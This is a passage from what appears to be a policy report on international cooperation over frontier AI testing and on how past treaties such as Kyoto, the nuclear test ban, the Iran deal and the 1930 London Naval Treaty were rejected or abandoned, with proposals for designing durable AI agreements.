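Governments have made the most progress on sharing test methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

That week, Republican senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether a British research centre had influenced American AI policy without registering as a foreign agent. He had objected to European influence on AI rules in general, so the network had a potential nationalist opponent in the Senate from its first days.

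Its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta, for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Members wanted to learn why different teams got different results from the same model. A later exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin. All three models had published weights, so every team could run its own copy and no company had to grant special access, which is the most contentious kind of sharing.

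In late 2024, Britain and the United States went further by themselves when their AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies took part voluntarily, and the two governments already shared intelligence closely.

China has never been a member of the network. Its AI safety body did not appear in public until February 2025, after the network had formed, and the network has since become harder to join. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from the US standards agency, describes American participation as a way to "counter authoritarian influence". American officials can use that description to defend the network to nationalists, but it would make inviting China awkward.

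Chinese experts work with some of the network's members outside it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore that May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Lab, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. The document recommends shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. Nobody from the American institute is on the list of contributors, although several American companies took part.

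### New names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris summit statement. The government said the institute would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

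The network also dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego that December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The new names probably helped to keep the United States involved. In February 2026 it voted against the UN's panel of AI experts, but that same month NIST published the network's list of agreed practices and said CAISI would use the network to advocate American interests. Both bodies had almost no power, but the network had fewer members, no connection to the UN and a subject that sounded like engineering.

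The technical work has continued. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance explains how to choose suitable tests, make results comparable, improve elicitation and keep proper logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan to work next on AI agents. Because the guidance is public, Chinese testers can use it too, so China's absence does little to stop methods from spreading.

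The institutes have also discussed how much to publish. Canada's institute recommends that testers explain their aims and methods but withhold material on weapons, hacking and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. This would protect the information that Bucknall and colleagues consider most sensitive, while still letting other countries judge whether a test was sound.

The network mainly lost its agreement about purpose. At the San Francisco meeting, members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes. Since the renaming, the network has concentrated on how to measure AI and said less about which dangers would justify withholding a model. But it never had the power to withhold one, so the change weakened it less than the new name might suggest.

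The effect of national rivalry is clearer with test results. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well have been right, but Chinese officials who saw a test used to advertise American products would have less reason to submit a model for the next one.

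### Early access for the American government

The US government meanwhile expanded its access to new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing and that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been updated. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring models' abilities.

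Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Anthropic could not identify its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it withdrew the models for everyone, including Americans. They call the order the first American export control on an AI model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that such measures are moving decisions about access out of open politics and into national security.

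Secrecy makes those decisions hard to contest. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the voluntary framework was complete, but the White House did not publish it. The organised domestic pressure was for more openness, with more than two dozen groups from the left and right asking for the framework's release in September (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

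### Britain loses access and regains it

That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Asked why, the official also said, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, the second model in a month that it had not submitted (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

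The request looks partly like backlash, because the government restricted a practice it had accepted and Britain had done nothing to provoke it. But there is no sign of a public campaign against British testers. Trump's views fit the request better. Two days before it became public, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The security reason also carries some weight, because a model that finds software weaknesses could expose American networks before those weaknesses were repaired. That would justify a delay, though it would apply equally to a model from a British company.

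By 11 October the White House had reversed the request, allowing American developers to give Britain early access again, according to a Telegraph report covered by The Straits Times. Neither government publicly explained the change, so it is unclear whether British diplomacy, the companies or the completion of American tests caused it.

The reversal lets Britain run its own tests but does not entitle it to see American results. The American process is classified, so officials would need clearance to share its findings even with an ally, and several network members, such as Kenya, have no comparable intelligence relationship with Washington. Two days after the reported reversal, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret and that outsiders could not tell whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

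British testers therefore depend on companies' goodwill and on the White House not objecting again. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI just as it regained access. Pressing that demand loudly could provoke the objection to "globalist" control that Britain's quiet testing arrangement had mostly avoided.

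## How agreements are rejected or abandoned

The White House could reverse itself on British testers within weeks because nobody had signed anything. Formal agreements take more effort to undo, but they can fail at more points. Legislators may rule one out before negotiators finish it or vote it down after a leader signs it, and a later leader may abandon it once it is in force. All three happened in the United States between 1997 and 2018.

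### Kyoto: a refusal in advance

In July 1997, five months before governments finished the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to tell President Bill Clinton not to sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period. The sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican.

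The resolution had no legal force, but it showed other governments what kind of agreement the Senate would refuse to ratify. Developing countries would not accept limits, because rich countries had caused most of the past emissions and had agreed in 1995 to act first. American negotiators accepted the protocol anyway and an official signed it in 1998, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate for a vote, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The Senate had effectively decided the outcome before the protocol was written.

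The complaint that China and India would gain at America's expense fits the definition of nationalist backlash. Coal and oil companies also opposed any limits, so industry lobbying explains part of the result. There was less hostility than the unanimous vote suggests, since some senators who wanted a climate agreement supported the resolution, hoping to strengthen the American negotiators.

### The test ban: 48 votes when 67 were needed

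The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. President Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later, but Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it. Democrats threatened to hold up other Senate business until they got a vote. On 30 September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them one within two weeks.

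Supporters then realised that they would lose. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few Republicans blocked the delay. On 13 October the treaty received 48 votes, with 51 against, when it needed 67 to pass. Under the two-thirds rule, 34 senators can stop a treaty, and the 17 smallest states, which elect 34 senators, contain only about 7% of Americans.

Opponents of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty mostly argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States could not trust its ageing warheads without testing them. These arguments reflect strategic distrust more than nationalism. Party rivalry mattered too. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, eight months after the Senate acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial. Polls at the time found that about four in five Americans supported the ban.

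The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still cannot take effect without American ratification, and Russia cited the US failure to ratify when it cancelled its own ratification in 2023. Yet the United States carried out no nuclear explosions in the 25 years after the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. A country may still refrain from what a rejected treaty would have banned if it has little to gain from doing so.

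### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It would enrich to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons usually need, and would remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. Barack Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Congress gave itself a chance to reject the deal, but only 58 senators voted to proceed to a final vote on rejection, two short of the 60 needed.

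In March 2015, while the Iran nuclear deal was still being negotiated, 47 Republican senators sent Iran's leaders an open letter saying that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump campaigned against the deal in 2016 and withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal after a long public campaign against it, although neither the terms nor Iran's compliance had changed. But Trump was a leader of that campaign, and polls in 2018 found that most Americans wanted to stay in the deal, so a committed minority and a president who agreed with it were enough to end US participation. His supporters also objected that the limits would expire and did not cover Iran's missiles, and people could make those objections without being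 nationalists.

### The London Naval Treaty of 1930

Japan's experience was harsher, because its government won every vote on a naval treaty but still lost. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited Japan to three battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. In 1930 the naval powers met in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Many Japanese officers thought an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender, so they wanted at least 70% of American strength. The cabinet adopted that demand in November 1929, according to *London Naval Conference*, a page from the National Diet Library, Japan's parliamentary library.

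The Americans objected, and the two delegations found a compromise. Japan got close to 70% overall but only 60% in heavy cruisers, the ships its navy cared about most. The cruiser limits appear in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*:

| Cruiser limits (tons) | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |

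Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who wanted to cut spending and improve relations with the West, was running the navy ministry while its minister was in London. This helped him get the compromise through the cabinet, and Japan signed on 22 April 1930.

Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval general staff, had apparently accepted the compromise at one point, but he then tried to persuade the Emperor to block the treaty. His supporters argued that the constitution gave the Emperor command of the armed forces, so a cabinet that overruled his naval chief was usurping the Emperor's authority. This argument turned a dispute about cruisers into one about who ruled Japan, and the opposition party, the Seiyūkai, took it up along with right-wing groups. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* lists Inukai Tsuyoshi, the party's leader, among the treaty's opponents, and shows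 that the navy was also divided.

Hamaguchi had won a large majority in February, and senior statesmen and much of the public supported him. He defeated the opposition in parliament and made the Privy Council, the Emperor's advisory body, consider the treaty. Japan ratified it on 2 October. *London Naval Treaty* (1930), a press report from Tokyo in the Wairarapa Daily Times, described "the most bitter conflict" between cabinet and navy, but also jubilation across the country.

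*Katō's final years*, a chapter on the admiral, describes how the navy immediately demanded the extra money that the cabinet had promised to remedy the treaty's "defects". American presidents have similarly promised military spending in exchange for senators' support. The money did not satisfy Japan's extremists. On 14 November a young member of a right-wing society shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died of complications the following August. The gunman reportedly said that Hamaguchi had violated the Emperor's right of command, but could not explain what that meant.

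### How much the treaty caused

In 1931 Japanese army officers seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, without the cabinet's permission. In 1932 naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai, although he had attacked the London Naval Treaty two years before. Japan announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, and in December 1934 it gave notice to end the Washington treaty. Any party could end that treaty after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, and one country's notice ended it for everyone (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Japan's delegates walked out of talks on a replacement in January 1936.

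Kawada (2004), in *Hamaguchi Osachi and the London Naval Treaty of 1930*, gives reason for caution about tracing all this to the treaty. He agrees that the dispute deeply affected Japan's fate, but argues that party government was working under Hamaguchi, since the cabinet had prevailed over the navy and the Privy Council. He also thinks that Hamaguchi and Katō would probably have clashed over something else, because they had incompatible ideas of how Japan should deal with the United States and China.

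The treaty probably did little to cause the seizure of Manchuria. The army had its own plans there and no stake in cruiser tonnage, and the Depression was ruining farmers and discrediting the political parties in any case. The treaty had a clearer effect on the navy, which forced several of its leading supporters into retirement in 1933 and 1934, leaving fewer officers willing to defend any limit. The London limits were due to expire at the end of 1936, so Japan's hardliners only had to prevent a renewal.

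An AI treaty could be vulnerable in the same way. A president might win the vote over the objections of intelligence agencies and developers, then depend on them to carry out the treaty and to advise on whether to renew it.

### Why states leave international organisations

Statistical evidence mostly points to causes of withdrawal other than nationalism, although famous cases like Japan's suggest otherwise. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no rise in the rate. Governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave, and about half of those that leave come back.

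A 2019 study tested nationalism against other explanations for about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. Nationalism, measured partly by whether the party in power was nationalist, was not a main cause. Countries were more likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when other states were leaving. Democracy also mattered, though less. Later work by the same two political scientists gives less weight to the influence of other states' departures. It finds that most exits are isolated, although a powerful state's departure can lead others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017.

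One explanation for withdrawals is that they are usually bargaining moves. A government that cannot change an organisation from inside threatens to leave, and a declining power has reason to make that threat before its influence shrinks further. For example, Trump threatened in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, then stayed after obtaining better terms.

Other researchers dispute parts of this. The political scientist Seung-Whan Choi finds that nationalism is an important cause of withdrawal. *On IGO withdrawal by states vs leaders, and exogenous measures for inference* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2021) discusses whether to study states or individual leaders and how to measure nationalism. Another analysis, of withdrawals from 1945 to 2014, supports the view that more powerful organisations lose more members, especially democracies, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no such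 link. The disagreement matters for AI because an organisation that could inspect data centres would be very powerful.

The 2019 test may also understate nationalism's influence. If nationalists take power and move a country's policies away from those of other countries, a statistical model can attribute the exit to the policy difference, even though nationalism caused that difference.

The data also leave out many agreements that resemble a limit on AI. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, by the same researchers, explains that they count only bodies with a founding treaty, at least three members and a secretariat, which excludes the Iran deal, the Paris climate agreement and New START. *Exiting Treaties* (2005), by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, gives a much larger total of more than 1,500 exits from treaties between 1945 and 2004.

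### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris agreement. That July his government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, on 31 December 2026. In January 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 more international bodies.

The figure of 66 exaggerates the change because, by Good Authority's count, only six are formal organisations. Some of the others have no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up. But the country had previously left only 18 formal organisations, never more than two in one year, so leaving six at once would still be unprecedented.

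Trump has kept the United States in the bodies where it has the most power, including the UN itself, NATO and the World Bank. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see the smaller exits partly as an appeal to voters who dislike "woke" policies and government waste. Their experiments suggest that the appeal can work. In four American surveys between 2016 and 2020, people were more likely to support leaving an organisation when they heard that leaving would serve the national interest (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024). Democrats tended to oppose withdrawal and Republicans to support it.

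Nationalism can therefore matter a great deal in one country even if it is a weak predictor across all of them. Many organisations survive a departure, and the remaining members sometimes agree more easily afterwards, as WHO members may have done on the pandemic agreement. But an organisation is more likely to collapse when founding members leave. One country's exit could be enough to end an AI agreement, because China would probably not keep limiting its frontier models if the United States stopped limiting its own.

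### Two proposals for limiting frontier AI

Two recent proposals for AI agreements deal with withdrawal in nearly opposite ways. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, worth roughly $500,000, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable.

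The limits would last until governments judged AI safe enough to develop further. The draft suggests conditions for this, such as years of success in aligning AI with human intentions and a development project under international monitoring. It allows a party to leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. But a country that left would have to hand over its covered AI chips and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or even military strikes.

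Finke, writing in July 2026, assumes that NATO and China have agreed to limit AI training. He finds that none of the eight earlier treaties he surveys sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. He recommends that a new organisation spend five years working out when the limits could safely be relaxed.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
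| Notice to leave | 12 months | 4 months |
| Main cost of leaving | Loss of AI chips, and possible attack | Damage to reputation |

Finke chose a four-month notice period because that is roughly the fastest anyone has completed a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to respond. A short notice period also makes signing less frightening to a government that may change its mind about AI. But it would let a newly inaugurated American president take the United States out of the agreement before the summer.

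The expiry date gives opponents another way to end the limits. If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, the limits would end unless they agreed on an extension. Opponents would only need to prevent agreement, as Japan's naval hardliners did. Finke warns that companies could also spend the last months preparing to expand and lobbying against renewal.

Scher and colleagues' draft makes leaving much harder, which would make ratification harder too. The Senate, which rejected the test ban for fear of hidden explosions, would have to approve foreign monitoring of private data centres and a clause requiring the country to surrender its chips if it left. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up America's technological lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic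 energy, also asked governments to give up a great deal. It failed partly over sovereignty and domestic politics, according to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, and the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

### Whether a collapse would be worse than with trade

When a trade agreement ends, tariffs rise and companies lose business over months or years. The harm is serious, but governments can negotiate again, and the remaining members still gain from trading with each other. Ending a limit on AI could be worse because countries could quickly regain the abilities they had held back.

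The arithmetic supports part of this claim. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, and 100 times that in about 12 days. Each operation would probably achieve more by then, too. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years despite the research ban, a run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computing at the start.

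An AI agreement could unravel faster than earlier arms limits did, because the chips that had been running permitted models would already be in place. Iran waited more than a year after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal before exceeding its enrichment limits, and took almost two more years to reach 60%. Japan began building the giant battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, ten months after the naval limits expired, and the ship entered service four years later. Both countries had to build or reinstall machinery.

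How quickly a country could resume AI development after leaving an agreement depends mostly on what happens to the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments decommissioned existing chips and the industry that makes them. Their draft agreement keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on a departing country to give them up. A government angry enough to leave might refuse, and other countries would then have to choose between accepting its return to the AI race and attacking a nuclear power.

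Besides computing power, developers would need to reassemble teams and repeat many experiments, which would take much longer than 12 days. Safety research done during the pause would remain useful after the limits ended, so an abandoned agreement could leave the world safer than no agreement if companies applied that research. They might be too rushed to do so, however, because each would know that its rivals had the same chips and the same reason to start first.

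## Ways to design agreements that survive domestic opposition

Negotiators have to work within their countries' politics, but they can choose an agreement's legal form, duration, scope and who checks compliance. Most choices that make an agreement easier to defend at home also weaken it as a safety measure. Compensating the losers, the usual remedy in trade, would help little, because the burden of an AI safety agreement falls on a few rich companies.

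### Treaty or executive agreement

An executive agreement avoids the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Congress can approve one by simple majorities in both houses or authorise it in advance, and presidents can make some on their own authority. Treaties and executive agreements are equally binding under international law.

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* examined 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012, of which only 5% were treaties and the rest were executive agreements. It compared how long they lasted using survival analysis, counting an agreement as ended when it dropped out of the government's published list. A typical treaty had about a 15% chance of ending during the period, compared with 40% to 50% for a similar executive agreement, depending on the measure. The gap remained after controlling for subject, partner country and the president's support in the Senate.

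Nyarko's explanation is that winning over two-thirds of the Senate takes so much effort that presidents attempt it only for promises they mean to keep. If so, putting a weakly supported promise into a treaty would not make it last. His data also leave out treaties that the Senate never approved, such as the nuclear test ban.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko ignored how long governments meant their agreements to last. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four successive executive agreements on surplus farm goods. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as the end of a commitment, although the cooperation continued. Koremenos adds that some treaties last because they require so little, such as several human rights treaties that have no end date.

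The advantage of treaties is therefore probably smaller than Nyarko's figures suggest. It would matter most when a hostile president took office. No Republican senator had voted for the Iran nuclear deal, so Trump could leave it without embarrassing any of them. Approval by simple majorities in both houses might give an AI agreement some of a treaty's protection, though 41 senators can usually block an ordinary bill.

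### Equal obligations

Visible, equal duties answer the charge that an agreement restricts one country but not its rival. This mattered in nuclear arms control. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers let the Soviet Union keep more of them than the United States, whose missiles carried more warheads. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, used the vote on the freeze to get Congress to demand that no future treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the same ceiling for both countries, 2,400 missiles and bombers.

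American conservatives already use the language of reciprocity. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reports that in May the White House described its relationship with China as resting on "fairness and reciprocity". Reciprocity also mattered in the experiments on foreign takeovers and in Chinese comments on the AI dialogue, so it is one of the few arguments likely to work in both countries.

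Equal rules can have unequal effects. Suppose ten American developers and five Chinese ones each had one serious incident a year. The United States would send ten warnings and receive five, and an opponent of the agreement could say the country gave away twice as much as it got. Requiring equal numbers, however, can weaken safety. If each side may inspect only three sites, inspectors will miss more in the country that has more sites. A safer design would give both countries the same definition of an incident and the same deadline for reporting it, and let the number of reports differ.

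### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a government suspend a promise for a while without breaking the agreement. Negotiators who need everyone's consent often settle for whatever suits "the most intransigent or risk-averse nations", according to *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a review of research on treaty design. A strong promise with an escape clause may be better than a weak promise without one.

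*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that first bargain over the penalty for using an escape clause, then repeatedly decide whether to keep their promises. Domestic pressure rises and falls unpredictably, so leaders sometimes want to break a promise they would normally keep.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a leader values the agreement's future at 5 points and would gain nothing extra at home by keeping the promise. Breaking it would gain the leader 2 points at home in an ordinary year and 6 in a year of backlash.

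| Penalty for using the clause | Ordinary year | Year of backlash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause (2 − 1 = 1) | Uses the clause (6 − 1 = 5) |
| 4 | Keeps the promise | Uses the clause (6 − 4 = 2) |
| 8 | Keeps the promise | Abandons the agreement (6 − 5 = 1) |

An escape clause lets a leader suspend a promise by accepting a penalty. If the penalty is low, the promise hardly binds the leader, and if it is very high, the leader quits the agreement. With a moderate penalty, the leader suspends the promise only when domestic pressure is severe, then returns to it. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that the clause makes an agreement easier to reach, because neither side has to keep to today's terms whatever happens later.

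Governments may exaggerate the pressure they face to use the escape clause. Bagwell and Staiger (2005) study this problem in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* and find that making governments wait before using the clause again can improve the agreement.

Both models concern trade, where a government can reverse a temporary tariff. A frontier AI model trained while a training limit was suspended would still exist after the suspension ended. Escape clauses therefore suit duties such as reporting incidents or hosting visits better than they suit limits on training. For example, a government that stopped sending reports for six months might lose access to the other side's reports for nine months.

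### Expiry dates

An expiry date addresses the fear that a country is giving something up for ever. Such dates are common, appearing in more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones, according to *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos's book on treaty design. In her sample of 234 agreements, 70% let a member withdraw and only about 6% had no expiry date, withdrawal clause or escape clause (Koremenos 2016, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*).

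Koremenos finds that governments choose expiry dates more often when the future is hard to predict, as it is with AI. One of her examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected to grow more coffee and wanted room to expand. A limited term let them agree, because they could renegotiate the quotas later. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983. Like the African exporters, China expects to gain ground, so it might accept terms for a few years that it would reject as permanent.

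Each renewal gives opponents a date to campaign around. Since American national elections fall in November of even-numbered years, renewals in the spring of odd-numbered years would keep the decision away from the height of a campaign. Automatic renewal would help more, because opponents would then have to persuade a leader to end the agreement instead of letting it expire. The risk to safety is that a bad agreement would also continue by default.

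The 1972 US-Soviet missile freeze was an executive agreement with a five-year term. When it expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a replacement. Cooperation can continue past an agreement's expiry date if both sides still want it.

### A narrow subject and checks from a distance

A narrow agreement gives fewer agencies, companies and legislators a reason to object. Brookings reports that the protocol Bessent described in May 2026 concerned best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. That September, the American proposal for incident warnings left out chip controls. But Stanciuc points out that Beijing has most consistently wanted to discuss those controls, so leaving them out gave China less reason to value the result.

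Two governments can also match each other's rules without creating a joint body. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. They signed no treaty, so legislatures had nothing to reject. They also agreed to no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. Washington and Beijing could each require their own developers to report AI incidents, and even nationalists who reject international bodies might accept that.

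Countries that check each other's compliance through their own intelligence don't have to be seen admitting foreign inspectors. The 1972 US-Soviet arms agreements relied on satellites and other national intelligence, and both governments promised not to interfere with them. Satellites can spot a large data centre being built, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart warn that secret sites may be hard to find and that developers could spread a training run over many small ones. They think whistleblowers and interviews with staff could reveal a lot, though a government that encouraged a rival's engineers to come forward might appear to be recruiting spies. Hardware checks could show more, but the dispute over backdoors has made people distrust them.

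### Private talks and early allies

Secret talks let negotiators explore a concession before opponents can denounce it, but keeping an agreement's terms secret can give those opponents a reason to attack it. Secret meetings between American and Iranian officials in Oman in 2013 prepared the way for the nuclear deal. In 2015 critics in Congress learned that Iran and the international inspectors had confidential arrangements about Iran's past weapons work. The critics called these "secret side deals" and used them to argue against the whole agreement.

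Governments could keep their negotiating offers private but publish their aims at the start and the full text of the agreement at the end. Unofficial talks also allow some privacy because no government has to defend them. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Kelly and Beall, describes quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing about the loss of human control over AI. Kelly is a former FBI agent and White House official, and Beall worked on AI at the Pentagon, so sceptics may find them harder to dismiss than career peace campaigners.

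Legislators who hear about negotiations early have less reason to feel deceived. In 1985 the Senate formed a bipartisan group to follow arms talks with the Soviet Union, and its members travelled to Geneva. The Senate later approved the treaty on medium-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 and the START treaty by 93 to 6. It rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, after senators had only two weeks to prepare for the vote. Other conditions also differed, since Republican presidents negotiated both successful treaties and relations with Moscow were improving.

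Senators' early reactions to the AI talks did not follow party lines. Semafor reported in May 2026 that James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wants mandatory AI testing at home, feared that China would steal intellectual property. Officials could address Blumenthal's concern by showing him a reporting form that contained no code or model weights. But sceptics may demand something in return for their support, as they did over arms control, and concessions such as more military AI or tighter chip controls could undo some of the safety benefit.

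### Presenting an agreement as protection

Supporters can describe an agreement as a defence of the nation. Bessent did this when he tied the AI talks to America's lead, and in May 2026 he called keeping that lead "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, called for a strong AI agreement as a test of Trump's skill as a dealmaker.

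There is little evidence on how well this works. The most relevant comes from the Engagious focus groups, where conservatives grudgingly accepted specific AI rules. However, the package they heard included stronger export controls on AI chips, which Beijing strongly opposes. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that Chinese state media have already accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. An agreement would be easier to explain in both countries if it were presented as protection from criminals, accidents and runaway systems rather than from the other country.

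### One agreement written two ways

Suppose the United States and China want to commit to warning each other of serious AI incidents within 24 hours. They could sign a treaty that allows international inspectors to visit laboratories after an incident. Alternatively, they could make a reciprocal executive agreement with renewable two-year terms, under which each government collects reports from its own developers and decides what to pass on.

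| | Inspection treaty | Renewable agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in Washington | Two-thirds of the Senate, then a law from both houses giving inspectors access and money | The president's signature and a report to Congress |
| Approval in Beijing | The leadership, the legislature's standing committee and, in practice, the security agencies | The leadership and the ministries that would run it |
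| Likely attack in America | Foreigners will enter American laboratories and steal secrets | The president bypassed Congress and trusts China's word |
| Likely attack in China | Inspectors will spy for Washington | Washington will use the reports to justify more restrictions |
| What it could detect | Some incidents that a government or company tried to hide | Only what a government knows and chooses to share |

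The US Senate can approve a treaty with an international inspectorate, as it did in 1997 with the Chemical Weapons Convention, by 74 votes to 26. But Congress then let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. In the convention's first 25 years, no member used its strongest tool, a surprise inspection of a country suspected of cheating. An AI inspectorate might likewise be weaker in practice than its treaty allows.

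As an illustration with invented numbers, a treaty might have a 20% chance of approval and, if approved, an 85% chance of lasting ten years. A renewable agreement might have a 90% chance of being signed and a 70% chance of surviving each renewal.

| | Inspection treaty | Renewable agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting the full ten years | 17% | 22% |
| Average number of years in force | Less than 2 | About 5 |

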